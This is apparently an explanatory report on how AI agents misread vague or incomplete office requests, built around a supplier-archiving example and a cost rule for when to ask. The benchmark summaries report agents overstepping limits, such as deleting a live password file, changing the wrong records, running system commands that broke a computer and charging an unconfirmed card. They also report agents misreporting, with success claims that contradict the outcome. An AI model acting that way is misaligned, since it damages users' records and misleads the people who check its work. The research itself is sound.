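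The officer should therefore write even a rough limit rather than none, though the invitation to use restricted material probably exaggerates the difference. A vague goal, however, can be worse than an obviously missing one if someone is available to answer questions. "Clear out" is risky because it reads like a complete instruction. An officer who doesn't yet know what should happen to the records could write, "I haven't decided whether to archive or delete these, so ask me." This makes the gap hard to miss, though neither team tested a sentence like it.

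### Details that a model can fill in

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a test closer to ordinary professional work. The researchers collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts compare the models' work with work by people. In one experiment, they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result.

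The expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts and struggled in particular to work out the context. The experiment tested a 2025 model on an early set of the tasks, and newer models may well find more of the missing information in the files. The shorter prompts left out several kinds of detail at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. The study used 60 requirements across three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated some requirements and omitted others. When requirements were omitted, models still met 41.1% of them at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for those that apply under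 certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

The models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, and current ones would probably guess more of the unstated details. The gap between format preferences and exceptions is likely to last longer, because many readers share the same format preferences, while exceptions are often specific to one workplace.

Miller's students in the personnel-office experiment seldom wrote conditions either. So people tend to leave out the details that models are worst at guessing. The officer can leave out the layout of the email and use the time to write down exceptions.

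Saved agents are a partial exception because the model behind them may change. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. If a team depends on a particular layout every month, it is worth specifying that layout in the saved instructions, even though the current model already produces it unprompted.

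### When more text stops helping

Writing down everything can make models less reliable. Yang and colleagues also found that performance at meeting stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as the list grew. The smaller model in that test had the most trouble.

Research on coding agents gives a better idea of the cost. Programmers often write standing instructions in a "context file" that the agent receives with each task, much like the saved instructions of an office agent. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of model and coding agent on 438 programming tasks, with and without these files. The files written by developers averaged 641 words.

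The files raised the cost of running the agents by more than 20% on average and did not significantly improve their success. The agents did follow the instructions, which led them to explore and test more. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a later study of two families of agents, also found no gain in correctness.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that files written by developers did significantly better than files generated by a model. This is a reason to be cautious about products that turn a short description into long saved instructions, although a purchasing agent may need different information from a coding agent.

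They advise including only what the agent needs and can't find elsewhere. A coding agent can read the whole project, so describing the project adds little, but the officer's rule about open contracts may not be written anywhere the agent can look. These studies judged whether the code passed its tests, which doesn't show whether written limits prevent harm. They support cutting background and repetition from a request, but not the limits.

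### The supplier request, rewritten

The original request was "Clear out the inactive suppliers and let everyone know." A better version is just over 100 words long. The table lists its lines from most to least valuable, so an officer who runs out of time can drop lines from the bottom.

| Kind of detail | What the officer writes |
| --- | --- |
| Limits | Don't delete any supplier record. Don't change any supplier that has an open contract. Don't email anyone outside the purchasing team. |
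| Exact target | The job covers suppliers with no order since 1 December 2025, except firms we registered after that date. |
| Wanted result | Set each one to "archived" so that nobody can place new orders with it, then email the purchasing team a list of what you changed. |
| Sources | Take order dates from the purchasing register, not from finance's list, and check contracts in the contracts system. |
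| When to stop and ask | If you can't open the contracts system, or you find more than 200 suppliers to archive, stop and ask me before changing anything. |

The limits come first because agents rarely ask about them and the finished work may not show that anything went wrong. The officer writes the limits in terms of actions and records the agent can recognise. "Be careful with important suppliers" would leave the agent to decide which suppliers are important, and it might not include the 25 with open contracts. If the agent can open bank details or other confidential records that the job doesn't need, the officer should also rule those out.

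Putting the target second is a judgement that goes beyond the measurements. Huang and colleagues recommend describing the limits, then the result, then the inputs. That order makes sense for a report, where someone can throw away a bad draft. But an agent that changes the wrong records can do damage before anybody sees the result, whereas a missing goal most often left work unfinished in their test.

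Targets also tend to look more exact than they are. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a tool that carries out computer commands given in ordinary language, gives the example of a request to delete all log files in a folder. The request doesn't specify whether to include subfolders or hidden files, or how to identify a log file. "Inactive suppliers" is ambiguous too. A date removes most of the ambiguity, and the exception protects newly registered firms.

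In the line about the result, "archived" replaces "clear out", and the explanation after it helps if the register uses another name for that status. The line also makes clear that the officer wants the change made. Otherwise, an agent might reasonably stop after listing the suppliers it recommends archiving. Naming the purchasing team makes clear who "everyone" meant.

The sources come lower because an agent can sometimes find the right one by searching, though this takes time and tokens. They should move up if only one of two similar registers is reliable. In one pairing of model and harness that Huang and colleagues examined closely, agents consulted irrelevant sources in 75.3% of runs when the context was ambiguous, compared with 1.2% when it was complete. Here, the agent can also use the sources line to find where to check for open contracts, which it needs to do to follow that limit.

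The last line covers problems the officer can foresee but not settle in advance. If the contracts system is unavailable, the agent can't tell which suppliers to leave alone. The figure of 200 is a rough check based on what the officer expects to find. If the agent returns 600 suppliers, it has probably misread the dates or opened the wrong list.

The officer leaves out the email's subject line, greeting and layout, since a current model will probably handle those acceptably. If this becomes a saved monthly job, "since 1 December 2025" would cover a longer period with every run, so the saved version should say "in the twelve months before this run" and exempt firms registered during those twelve months.

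## How agents misread incomplete requests

The rewritten supplier request is more than ten times as long as the original, and many people will keep sending requests closer to the short version. Researchers who test agents on incomplete requests repeatedly find the same kinds of misreading. The table describes five, with signs the purchasing officer might notice.

| Misreading | How it happens | What the officer might see |
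| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting on the wrong object | Several records fit the description and the agent picks one | A normal report of success that names the wrong supplier, or names none |
| Doing more than asked | An easy route to the result also changes other things | The right change, followed by complaints from another team |
| Filling a gap with an unstated assumption | The agent lacks a fact and uses a likely value | A date, amount or definition that nobody supplied |
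| Pursuing an impossible or contradictory goal | The agent works out how to do the job without settling whether it can or should | Repeated attempts, a workaround, or a claim to have done something impossible |
| Skipping steps of a written procedure | The agent chooses its own next step and misses one | A finished case with no trace of a required check |

Most of these signs are easy to miss because the agent finishes and reports success. They can also look like ordinary mistakes. In its published rules for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes misunderstanding a task from understanding it but carrying it out badly. It recommends clarifying questions for the first problem and control of side effects for the second. If an agent archives a supplier with an open contract, the user can't tell from the damaged record whether the agent misunderstood "inactive" or understood the word and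 searched badly.

### Acting on the wrong object

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a test of what agents do when a request doesn't make clear what to change. It has 69 families of system-administration tasks, such as deleting an old copy of a project, silencing an alert or undoing a software release. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool.

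Within a family, the computer environment and the correct action stayed the same. Only the wording changed, in three respects:

- Clarity of intent had four levels. The clearest stated the action in full, and the others removed context and added hints that the system was in live use.
- Certainty of target also had four levels, from an exact name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several candidates.
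- Potential damage had two levels. The request placed the operation either on a contained system or on a shared or live one, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

That makes 32 wordings per family and 2,208 prompts in total. Five pairings of model and harness ran the prompts with confirmation switched off, so no person approved any action. Software then compared the environment before and after each run. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent made the intended change and no others. Any other action counted as crossing a boundary, because the agent had touched the wrong object, gone further than necessary, or both.

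The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted. Each row averages over the other two respects, so the first row includes requests with a named target but a vague intent.

| Wording | Safe success | Wrong object | Went too far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target named exactly | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target at its vaguest | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent stated in full | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
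| Intent at its vaguest | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Lower potential damage | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Higher potential damage | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Requests did by far the most harm when they were vague about which object to act on. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from what they could see and acted on it without confirming the choice. Vagueness about the action did less harm, because an agent could often work out what the person wanted done when the request named one specific object.

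The fall to 8.6% is partly a result of the test's design. If "the old one" fits several candidates and only one counts as correct, even a sensible guess will often fail. The figure therefore reflects the risk of guessing more than the agents' skill. It is more revealing that the agents so often chose to guess. They acted in 59.5% of runs when the request was vaguest, compared with 70.9% when it named the target exactly.

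Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 64.0% of the higher-damage runs and 65.5% of the lower-damage ones, whereas a person who learned that a mistake would hit a live system would probably slow down. This comparison used only two levels of damage, so it is a weaker test than the other two comparisons, but the result was similar in all five pairings.

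The paper's abstract says that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the pairing of model and harness, but the body explains that this range counts only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 model in the Claude Code harness acted in about 48% of runs and crossed a boundary in 27.0% of all runs, which is 55.8% of the runs in which it acted.

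Which agent looks best also depends on whether rates are calculated over all runs or only over those in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4, running in the OpenCode harness, acted in 83% of runs. Over all runs, it had the highest rates of both safe success (36.8%) and crossing a boundary (46.3%). An office that compared agents only by safe success over all runs would choose this one and also get the most boundary crossings.

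### When the agents asked

The pairings differed enormously in how often they asked a question instead of acting.

| Model and harness | Runs that ended in a question | Runs that crossed a boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 44.5% | 27.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 38.3% | 27.9% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 31.8% | 32.6% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 10.5% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 1.7% | 46.3% |

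Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but vaguer intent had a less regular effect. With Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the share of runs ending in a question rose from 30.2% at the clearest level of intent to 63.1% at the third level, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. Higher potential damage raised that share only from 42.0% to 47.1%.

Ji and colleagues explain this by whether the agent has something specific to ask about. When four records fit a description, the agent can list them and ask which one the person means. A very vague intent doesn't give it such clear options, and a warning of danger doesn't point to any missing fact. This explanation is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that agents seldom ask about missing limits. The agent might well ask the purchasing officer which of two registers to use, but not whether deletion is allowed.

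The harness also affected how often a model asked questions. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own harness as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis, a plan or a trial run that changed nothing. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking easier by giving the model a specific tool for it, but they didn't test this. The officer could easily mistake an unfinished plan with no question attached for finished work. Models refused outright in no more than 2.5% of runs in any pairing of model and harness.

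### Doing more than asked

An agent can find the right object and still change too much. In UnderSpecBench, this depended heavily on whether the task changed one self-contained object, such as a file or work ticket, or a shared setting.

In the seven task categories with bounded objects, agents went too far in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. The other two categories involved shared controls, such as the rules that route traffic, send alerts or set how long data is kept. In those, agents went too far in 59.8% and 77.2% of runs, and safe success fell to 16.6% and 12.6%.

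In office software, how far an agent's mistake spreads can depend on whether a setting applies to one record or many. Suppose a purchasing officer asks an agent to stop sending payment reminders to one supplier. If each supplier's entry has its own reminder box, a mistake will probably stay within that entry. But if a single rule sends reminders to all 1,200 suppliers, the easiest way to stop one supplier's reminders may be to switch off the rule for everyone. The request is equally clear in both cases, and the officer may not know which way the system works. The same problem can occur with mailing lists, document templates, approval rules and folder permissions.

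Ji and colleagues think the shared setting is the cause. That is plausible, but they compared different tasks, and the ones with shared controls may be harder in other ways. When they tested wording, they kept the task the same and changed only the wording. They treat the 77.2% as only a sign of a trend because it is based on few tasks.

Agents are especially likely to do too much when asked to tidy up. In one scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four products tested deleted the password file.

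The full test had 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Each request had two versions, identical except that only one stated what the user had agreed to. In a set of paired scenarios, removing that statement raised Claude Code's rate of unauthorised actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. In the full test, removing it raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model tested in more than one product.

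Qu and colleagues regard this as a measurement problem, because a test that spells out the boundaries no longer shows whether agents can infer them. It is good news for the officer, since the agents could keep to a written boundary.

Results again depended on the harness. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had overstepping rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products. The rate for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. The researchers turned off permission checks and kept only scenarios with traps for an overeager agent, so these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in normal use. The differences between wordings and products are better evidence than the rates themselves.

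### Filling a gap with an assumption

When a fact is missing, asking and guessing aren't the only choices. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, lists five responses. An agent can:

- ask and wait for the answer
- ask while going ahead
- go ahead and point out its assumption
- go ahead and treat the assumption as fact
- leave out the part that needed the fact, without explanation

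The officer is least likely to notice the last two. If the agent reports only that it archived the inactive suppliers, the officer can't tell how it defined "inactive." The officer could object to the definition if the agent wrote, "I archived 180 suppliers, counting any without an order in twelve months as inactive."

*EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) tested nine recent models on office-style tasks with missing, conflicting or irrelevant information, and provided a simulated user who could answer questions. In three published failures, the agent decided an unresolved point without asking the user, although the same model had passed when given complete information.

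In one case, GPT-5.5 had to buy camping supplies, and it was unclear whether to count equipment that someone named Sam had promised. The agent didn't count it and ordered four sleeping pads. In another, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra was supposed to create a task only if a figure met a certain condition, but nobody had confirmed the latest revision of that figure. The agent ignored the revision and created no task. In a third, an agent running a model called HY4 charged a payment card that the user hadn't confirmed.

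The first two agents said in their replies that they had left out the pledge or the revision, so an attentive reader could have caught the mistake. The third called its choice "the designated Discover card", which made a guess look like a fact.

Some guesses turn out right, and the results look the same as well-founded ones. In 22.7% of the successful runs on the easier tasks with imperfect instructions, the agent lacked some of the information it needed. Xu and colleagues call these runs guesses, though they include some in which the agent hadn't read every relevant file.

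GPT-6 Astra did much better than most. It passed 82.3% of the easier tests, and in 81.0% of the tests it both passed and had the necessary information, so very few of its passes depended on guesses. When one, two or three facts were missing, it asked the user for an average of 1.0, 2.1 and 3.1 facts, while GPT-5.5 asked for 0.3, 1.0 and 1.6. On harder tasks, with databases and many files, all nine models asked the user for almost nothing. Xu and colleagues had no reliable count of how many questions those tasks required, so this doesn't prove that the models should have asked more.

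Vague words seem to encourage wrong assumptions. In the pairing that Huang and colleagues examined closely, agents used tools suited to a different goal in 72.8% of runs when the goal was ambiguous and 27.2% when it was missing.

### Pursuing a goal that can't work

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) use "blind goal-directedness" to mean an agent's tendency to pursue a request whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their test, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer, 30 for each of three patterns of this behavior. A language model judged whether each agent showed an intention to do something undesirable and whether it fully carried that out.

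| Pattern | Example | Showed the intention | Carried it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring context | Sharing meeting notes with colleagues without noticing private remarks in them | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Making assumptions when a request is ambiguous | Running one of two clean-up programs on the strength of its name, and deleting every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Pursuing contradictory or impossible goals | "Protecting" confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
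| Average | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Agents given contradictory or impossible goals formed bad intentions most often but completed their actions least often, mainly because nearly half of those tasks were impossible. Failed attempts could still do damage. When asked to create a 20,000-gigabyte section on a 54-gigabyte disk, some agents failed to do it through the normal settings, then tried powerful system commands, and sometimes left the computer unable to start.

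Shayegani and colleagues found three problems in the agents' written reasoning. Some agents considered only how to take the next step, such as where to click, and never whether to take it. Others recognised the danger and acted anyway. In the confidential-files task, one agent noted that full access for everyone was insecure, recommended a safer setting and then applied the insecure one. Someone who read only its reasoning could conclude that it had avoided the mistake. A third group justified a bad action by saying that the user had requested it.

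The researchers also added general warnings to the agents' standing instructions. One version told agents to consider safety, privacy and feasibility, and another also told them to pause and reflect before each step. The reflective version reduced the rate of bad intentions from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1, and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. The rates for other models changed less. Adding a sentence such as "think carefully before acting" probably helps, but even in the best of these results, about one task in five still produced a bad intention.

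The averages don't represent everyday failure rates, because the researchers refined the tasks through repeated trials until they reliably produced the behaviour, and limited the agents to 15 steps. The nine models, which also included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now more than a year old. Two small models had just as many bad intentions as the rest but carried out fewer bad actions because they were less able to complete them. A more capable model can therefore be riskier if its judgement doesn't improve too.

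The officer might make an impossible request, such as asking the agent to leave out suppliers with open contracts when it has no access to the contracts system. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), a study of agents that set up software, points out that if a task has no valid solution, any report of success must involve an unintended shortcut. So if this agent reports that it checked the contracts of all 180 suppliers, the report is false, but the officer can recognise that only if they know what the agent can access.

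### Skipping steps of a written procedure

Agents can also drift from written procedures, which many offices already have and might attach to a short request to fill in the missing details. *COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026) distinguishes taking the wrong path through a procedure from taking the right path but carrying out a step incorrectly.

In one example of a wrong path, a user asks about the weather at the Grand Canyon. The procedure requires the agent to use a location the user has already given, but the agent looks one up instead. In an example of a badly executed step, an airline's procedure requires the agent to get a passenger's date of birth from the customer profile, but the agent invents one.

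Longer procedures give an agent more chances to go wrong. In a small test with the model GLM-5.1, Wang and colleagues increased the number of successive decisions from two to ten. The share of cases in which the agent followed the correct path throughout fell from 80% to 25%. Most of this drop would occur even if the agent were equally accurate at every decision. At about 89% accuracy per decision, it would get two in a row right in 80% of cases, but ten in a row in only about 33%. The measured 25% is lower, but with 20 cases at each length, the difference may be chance.

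COVENANT, the system they built, turns the text into a controlled sequence before the agent starts. Programmers call this kind of translation compiling. It works as follows:

1. Software splits the document at headings, numbered steps and paragraphs. A language model labels each piece and picks out the actions and conditions.
2. Conventional software assembles these into something like a flowchart, with each "if" leading to explicit alternatives.
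3. During the job, a controller shows the agent only the current step and the information relevant to it.
4. The controller checks the result. If it fails, the agent gets an explanation and tries again. If it passes, the controller moves to the next step.

The agent still does the work but no longer chooses the next step. In a supplier procedure, for example, the controller would offer "archive this supplier" only after it had accepted a result for "check for open contracts".

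Wang and colleagues tested 25 combinations of model and agent software on 120 cases in areas such as airline bookings and retail orders. The success rate rose from 43.2% to 73.1% on average, and from 50.0% to 83.3% in the best combination. Based on a language model's classification of the failures, the share of runs that failed because the agent drifted from the procedure fell from 51.0% to 22.6%.

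Without COVENANT, agents carried out a step incorrectly in 38.1% of runs and skipped steps or took a wrong path in 12.9%. Although incorrect execution was more common, controlling the order of steps seems to bring most of the benefit. In 85 cases, success rose from 40.0% to 70.6% when the controller chose the next step, and to 74.1% when it also checked results. The researchers are cautious about this comparison because it mixed two versions of their software, and the checks slightly reduced success on the full set of cases.

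Success on airline bookings fell by 4.0 percentage points. One task required the agent to cancel every reservation for a single passenger that met certain conditions. With COVENANT, agents often cancelled one and stopped, because the flowchart didn't show that the step had to be repeated for each reservation. An officer with 180 suppliers to process could have the same problem, because a procedure that describes how to handle "the supplier" may not include a step for moving on to the next one.

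COVENANT also takes longer, averaging 360 seconds per case instead of 145. The flowchart may not match the original text, and because the researchers prepared the flowcharts during development, the test doesn't show how well the system would convert an unfamiliar office manual. When the check comes after an action, such as sending an email, rejecting the result can't undo it. COVENANT can only hold an agent to what someone has written down.

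### From system administration to office work

UnderSpecBench is the most careful of these tests on vague wording, but its conditions differ from those in a purchasing office. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small, less capable models, and Ji and colleagues don't give the size of DeepSeek-v4. The agents did system administration tasks in isolated test environments, without the knowledge of an organisation that a real administrator would use to tell which object somebody meant. Nobody answered the agents' questions or approved their changes. The test's percentages therefore can't predict how often an office agent will damage records.

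The effect of a vague target is more likely to carry over to office work, because it depends on having several similar things to choose from. Offices have many of these, such as two suppliers with nearly the same name or four versions of a contract.

Developers report that they have reduced the problem in newer models but not solved it. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

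*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of how current models handle everyday wording. It tested nine models on 74 web tasks, including hiring a freelancer and sending email. Each model received the original instruction for each task and four versions that a language model had rewritten in the style of different people, such as an expert or a retired person with a secondary education. On average, the models met 68.9% of the requirements with the original wording and 44.1% with the rewritten versions. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had a similar drop, from 67.5% to 43.4%.

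Among the runs that did worse than the original, just 17.1% lost points solely because the simulated person never mentioned a requirement. In 59.9%, the agent tried to meet the requirements the person had mentioned but got at least one wrong. Another 11.2% counted as failures because the agent correctly stopped for a draft or review, as the person had asked.

Unmentioned requirements accounted for 22.9% of the losing runs for the simulated retired people, compared with 6.2% for experts. These shares may understate the effect of poor wording, because a requirement counted as mentioned even if the person described it only loosely. Simulated people may also be easier to understand than real ones. Li and colleagues cite an experiment with 451 people in which simulated users gave more complete information at the start.

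The agents' final messages also contradicted the actual outcome in 26% of losing runs on tasks that changed something and 45% of losing runs on tasks that gathered information.

There is much less evidence from real people using agents for their own work. One example is *Are We There Yet?* (2026), which covers 1,258 commands that blind people gave to agents while working in 12 desktop applications. The agents completed a useful share of the tasks but were unreliable. Their failures included losing track of the limits people had set, planning poorly, and struggling to identify the right item on the screen.

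## When an agent should stop and ask

An agent can damage records by guessing what a vague request means, but it saves no time if it asks about everything. If it sent the purchasing officer a separate question about each of the 180 inactive suppliers, the officer might as well do the job by hand. A short calculation shows when an answer is worth the interruption.

### Weighing a wrong guess against an interruption

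Suppose the agent has a best guess at what the officer wants. Let p be the chance that the guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the loss from interrupting the officer, with L and c measured in the same unit, such as hours of staff time.

If the agent acts on its guess, it loses nothing when the guess is right and L when the guess is wrong. The expected loss, which is the average over many such decisions, is therefore (1 − p)L. If the agent asks first, the interruption costs c, and the agent then does the right thing. So the agent should ask when

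(1 − p)L > c

The agent should act without asking only if p is at least 1 − c/L, so the more damage a mistake could do, the more certain the agent has to be.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure of its guess (p = 0.9) and a question takes six minutes of the officer's time (c = 0.1 hour). If the agent takes "clear out" to mean deleting the records, and rebuilding them after a mistake would take 50 hours, the expected loss is (1 − 0.9) × 50 = 5 hours. That is fifty times as long as the question takes, so the agent should ask. If it plans to archive the suppliers instead, and somebody could undo that in half an hour, the expected loss is (1 − 0.9) × 0.5 = 0.05 hour, or three minutes. That is less time than the question takes, so the agent should go ahead and report what it did.

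The agent is equally sure of its guess in both cases, so it can't decide whether to ask based on confidence alone. With these values of p and c, it should ask when a mistake would take more than an hour to repair.

The half-hour repair time for archiving assumes that somebody notices the mistake soon, which is why the agent needs to report what it did, and that somebody can restore all the suppliers at once. If a colleague had to restore the 25 suppliers with open contracts one by one, at ten minutes each, the repair would take more than four hours. The expected loss would then be 25 minutes, and the agent should ask. A single answer about what "inactive" means would correct the error for every record it affects.

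### An email program from 1999

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Horvitz at Microsoft Research, gives a more general version of this rule. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. The paper's example is LookOut, a program that examined each email a person opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the person, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

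Horvitz assigned a value, called a utility, to each possible outcome. For example, u(A,G) is the utility of acting when the person has the goal in question, and u(A,¬G) is the utility of acting when the person doesn't. If p is the probability that the person has the goal, the expected utility of acting is

p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

The formulas for doing nothing and for asking have the same form. The program should pick the option with the highest expected utility. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against p, and the points where the lines cross give two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

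The rule for the supplier request gives the upper threshold. If a correct action has utility 0, a wrong action −L and a question −c, acting is better than asking when (1 − p)L is less than c, where p is the probability that the action is correct. LookOut also needed a lower threshold because many emails have nothing to do with appointments, but it isn't needed here because the officer has already asked for something to be done.

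The thresholds also depend on the circumstances. As Horvitz points out, an unwanted action does more harm when the person is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts. If the person is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act at a lower probability. LookOut let people set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves.

An unsure agent can also take a smaller step instead of asking or acting on its full guess. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly in such cases. When LookOut couldn't identify the exact time of a proposed meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the person. Similarly, an agent that can't tell whether the officer wants the suppliers deleted or archived could archive them for now. Archiving has a much smaller L than deleting, and it may make the question unnecessary.

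### What the calculation leaves out

The simple rule assumes that an answer settles the matter. In practice, the officer might misread the question or not know the answer. Let q be the chance that asking does settle it, and suppose the agent otherwise falls back on its original guess. Asking then costs c + (1 − q)(1 − p)L on average, so the agent should ask when

q(1 − p)L > c

With q = 0.5, spending six minutes to ask about the deletion would still save an expected 2.5 hours. For smaller losses, a question that is unlikely to get a usable answer may not be worth asking.

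The agent also has to estimate L and c, often without the facts it needs. It may not know whether the supplier register has a backup or whether the officer is on leave until Monday. The burden of asking, c, includes more than the time it takes to answer. Pu and colleagues count the effort of switching between tasks, the delay while the work waits, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much. L has to include losses to other people, such as a supplier who can't get paid, or the agent will take risks without weighing the harm to them.

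An agent can also guess wrong in several ways, some of which waste minutes and others days. The simple rule uses one figure for L, which works if L is the average loss across the wrong guesses, weighted by how likely each one is. A disastrous guess can account for most of that average even if it is unlikely.

### When the agent is too sure of itself

Of the three quantities, p is probably the hardest to trust. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) cites earlier research in which agents tended to be systematically overconfident. The table applies the rule to three mistakes, keeping the time lost to a question at 0.1 hour. The email case is also invented. The figures in brackets are the expected losses, in hours, that the agent would calculate at each confidence level.

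| Possible mistake | Time to repair | Ask if p is below | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archiving the wrong suppliers | 0.5 hour | 0.8 | Act (0.05) | Act (0.005) | Act (0.0005) |
| Emailing the wrong people | 5 hours | 0.98 | Ask (0.5) | Act (0.05) | Act (0.005) |
| Deleting the wrong suppliers | 50 hours | 0.998 | Ask (5) | Ask (0.5) | Act (0.05) |

Suppose the agent's guesses are right 90% of the time. If it believes they are right 99% of the time, it sends the email without asking, expecting to lose three minutes on average when the true figure is half an hour. If it believes they are right 99.9% of the time, it also deletes the records without asking, and the true expected loss is five hours. Its overconfidence doesn't change the decision on archiving, because 90% was already enough to go ahead without asking.

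Only extreme overconfidence therefore changes the decision on a very damaging action, but the harm is large when it does. An agent would also need to tell 99.8% confidence from 99.9%, which is too fine a distinction to expect from a language model's estimate of its own confidence. For deletion, it is safer for the agent to ignore p and always ask. An estimate of p is more useful for actions in the middle of the table, where an error sets the work back by hours rather than days.

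### What happened when agents could ask

The rule describes when asking should be worthwhile. To measure how much asking helps in practice, Pu and colleagues built LHAW, a method that removes details from complete tasks and tests how agents handle the missing information.

A language model divided each task's instructions into separate details. It scored each detail from 0 to 1 for how likely its removal was to make the task fail (criticality) and how easily an agent could infer it (guessability). The researchers ranked the details by criticality × (1 − guessability). This is close to (1 − p)L in the basic rule, because a missing detail matters most when it is both important and hard to guess.

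Software then deleted one or two pieces, and the researchers ran agents on the result several times to see whether the gap mattered. They sorted the incomplete versions as follows:

- Outcome-critical: every attempt failed.
- Divergent: some attempts succeeded, but the results varied.
- Benign: the agents reliably worked out the missing detail.
- New task: the agents consistently completed a different but valid task.

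They discarded the last group. One example is "find all users aged 18 to 34" with the age range removed, which leaves a valid request for all users, so an agent that carries it out hasn't misread anything. Of the remaining 285 versions, 121 were outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. They came from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas, which covers the use of many different tools; SWE-Bench Pro, which covers software repairs; and TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company with tasks in areas such as finance and human resources.

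The agents could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions and the missing details. It answered questions about those details and told the agent to use its best judgement on anything else. The next table gives the results for 100 incomplete task versions from MCP-Atlas. Success means at least one of three attempts met at least 75% of the task's requirements.

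| Model | Full instructions | Details missing, couldn't ask | Details missing, could ask | Runs with a question | Points gained per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

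When Opus 4.5 could ask questions, its success rate on incomplete instructions rose from 47% to 78%, recovering 31 of the 53 points it had lost. The size of the loss partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve with full instructions, so those three were bound to score 100% on the full versions. They also selected the incomplete versions so that half were ones agents had failed every time. The 47% therefore isn't an estimate of how often an agent succeeds with an ordinary vague request. The rise to 78% is more informative, because the tasks were the same and only the chance to ask had changed.

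GPT-5.2 asked questions in almost every run and gained about as much as Opus 4.5, but it gained roughly half as much per question. The extra questions might not bother an office that cares mostly about finished work, but they probably would if the same person had to answer questions from ten agents.

A model that often asks questions in one kind of work may rarely ask in another. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs on MCP-Atlas but 11% of runs on software repairs, where having a user available didn't raise its success rate. Gemini 3 Flash never asked on the repairs. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of the repair runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91% when a user was available.

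The gains were small on the tasks that most resemble office work. In TheAgentCompany, being able to ask raised success by 4.2 to 7.1 points, depending on the model. Opus 4.5 reached 38.9%, compared with 61.5% on the original tasks. The test used 85 versions of only 13 tasks, and the models often failed them even with full instructions, so a good answer couldn't always lead to success. Still, the results are a reason not to expect a 31-point gain in office work such as purchasing.

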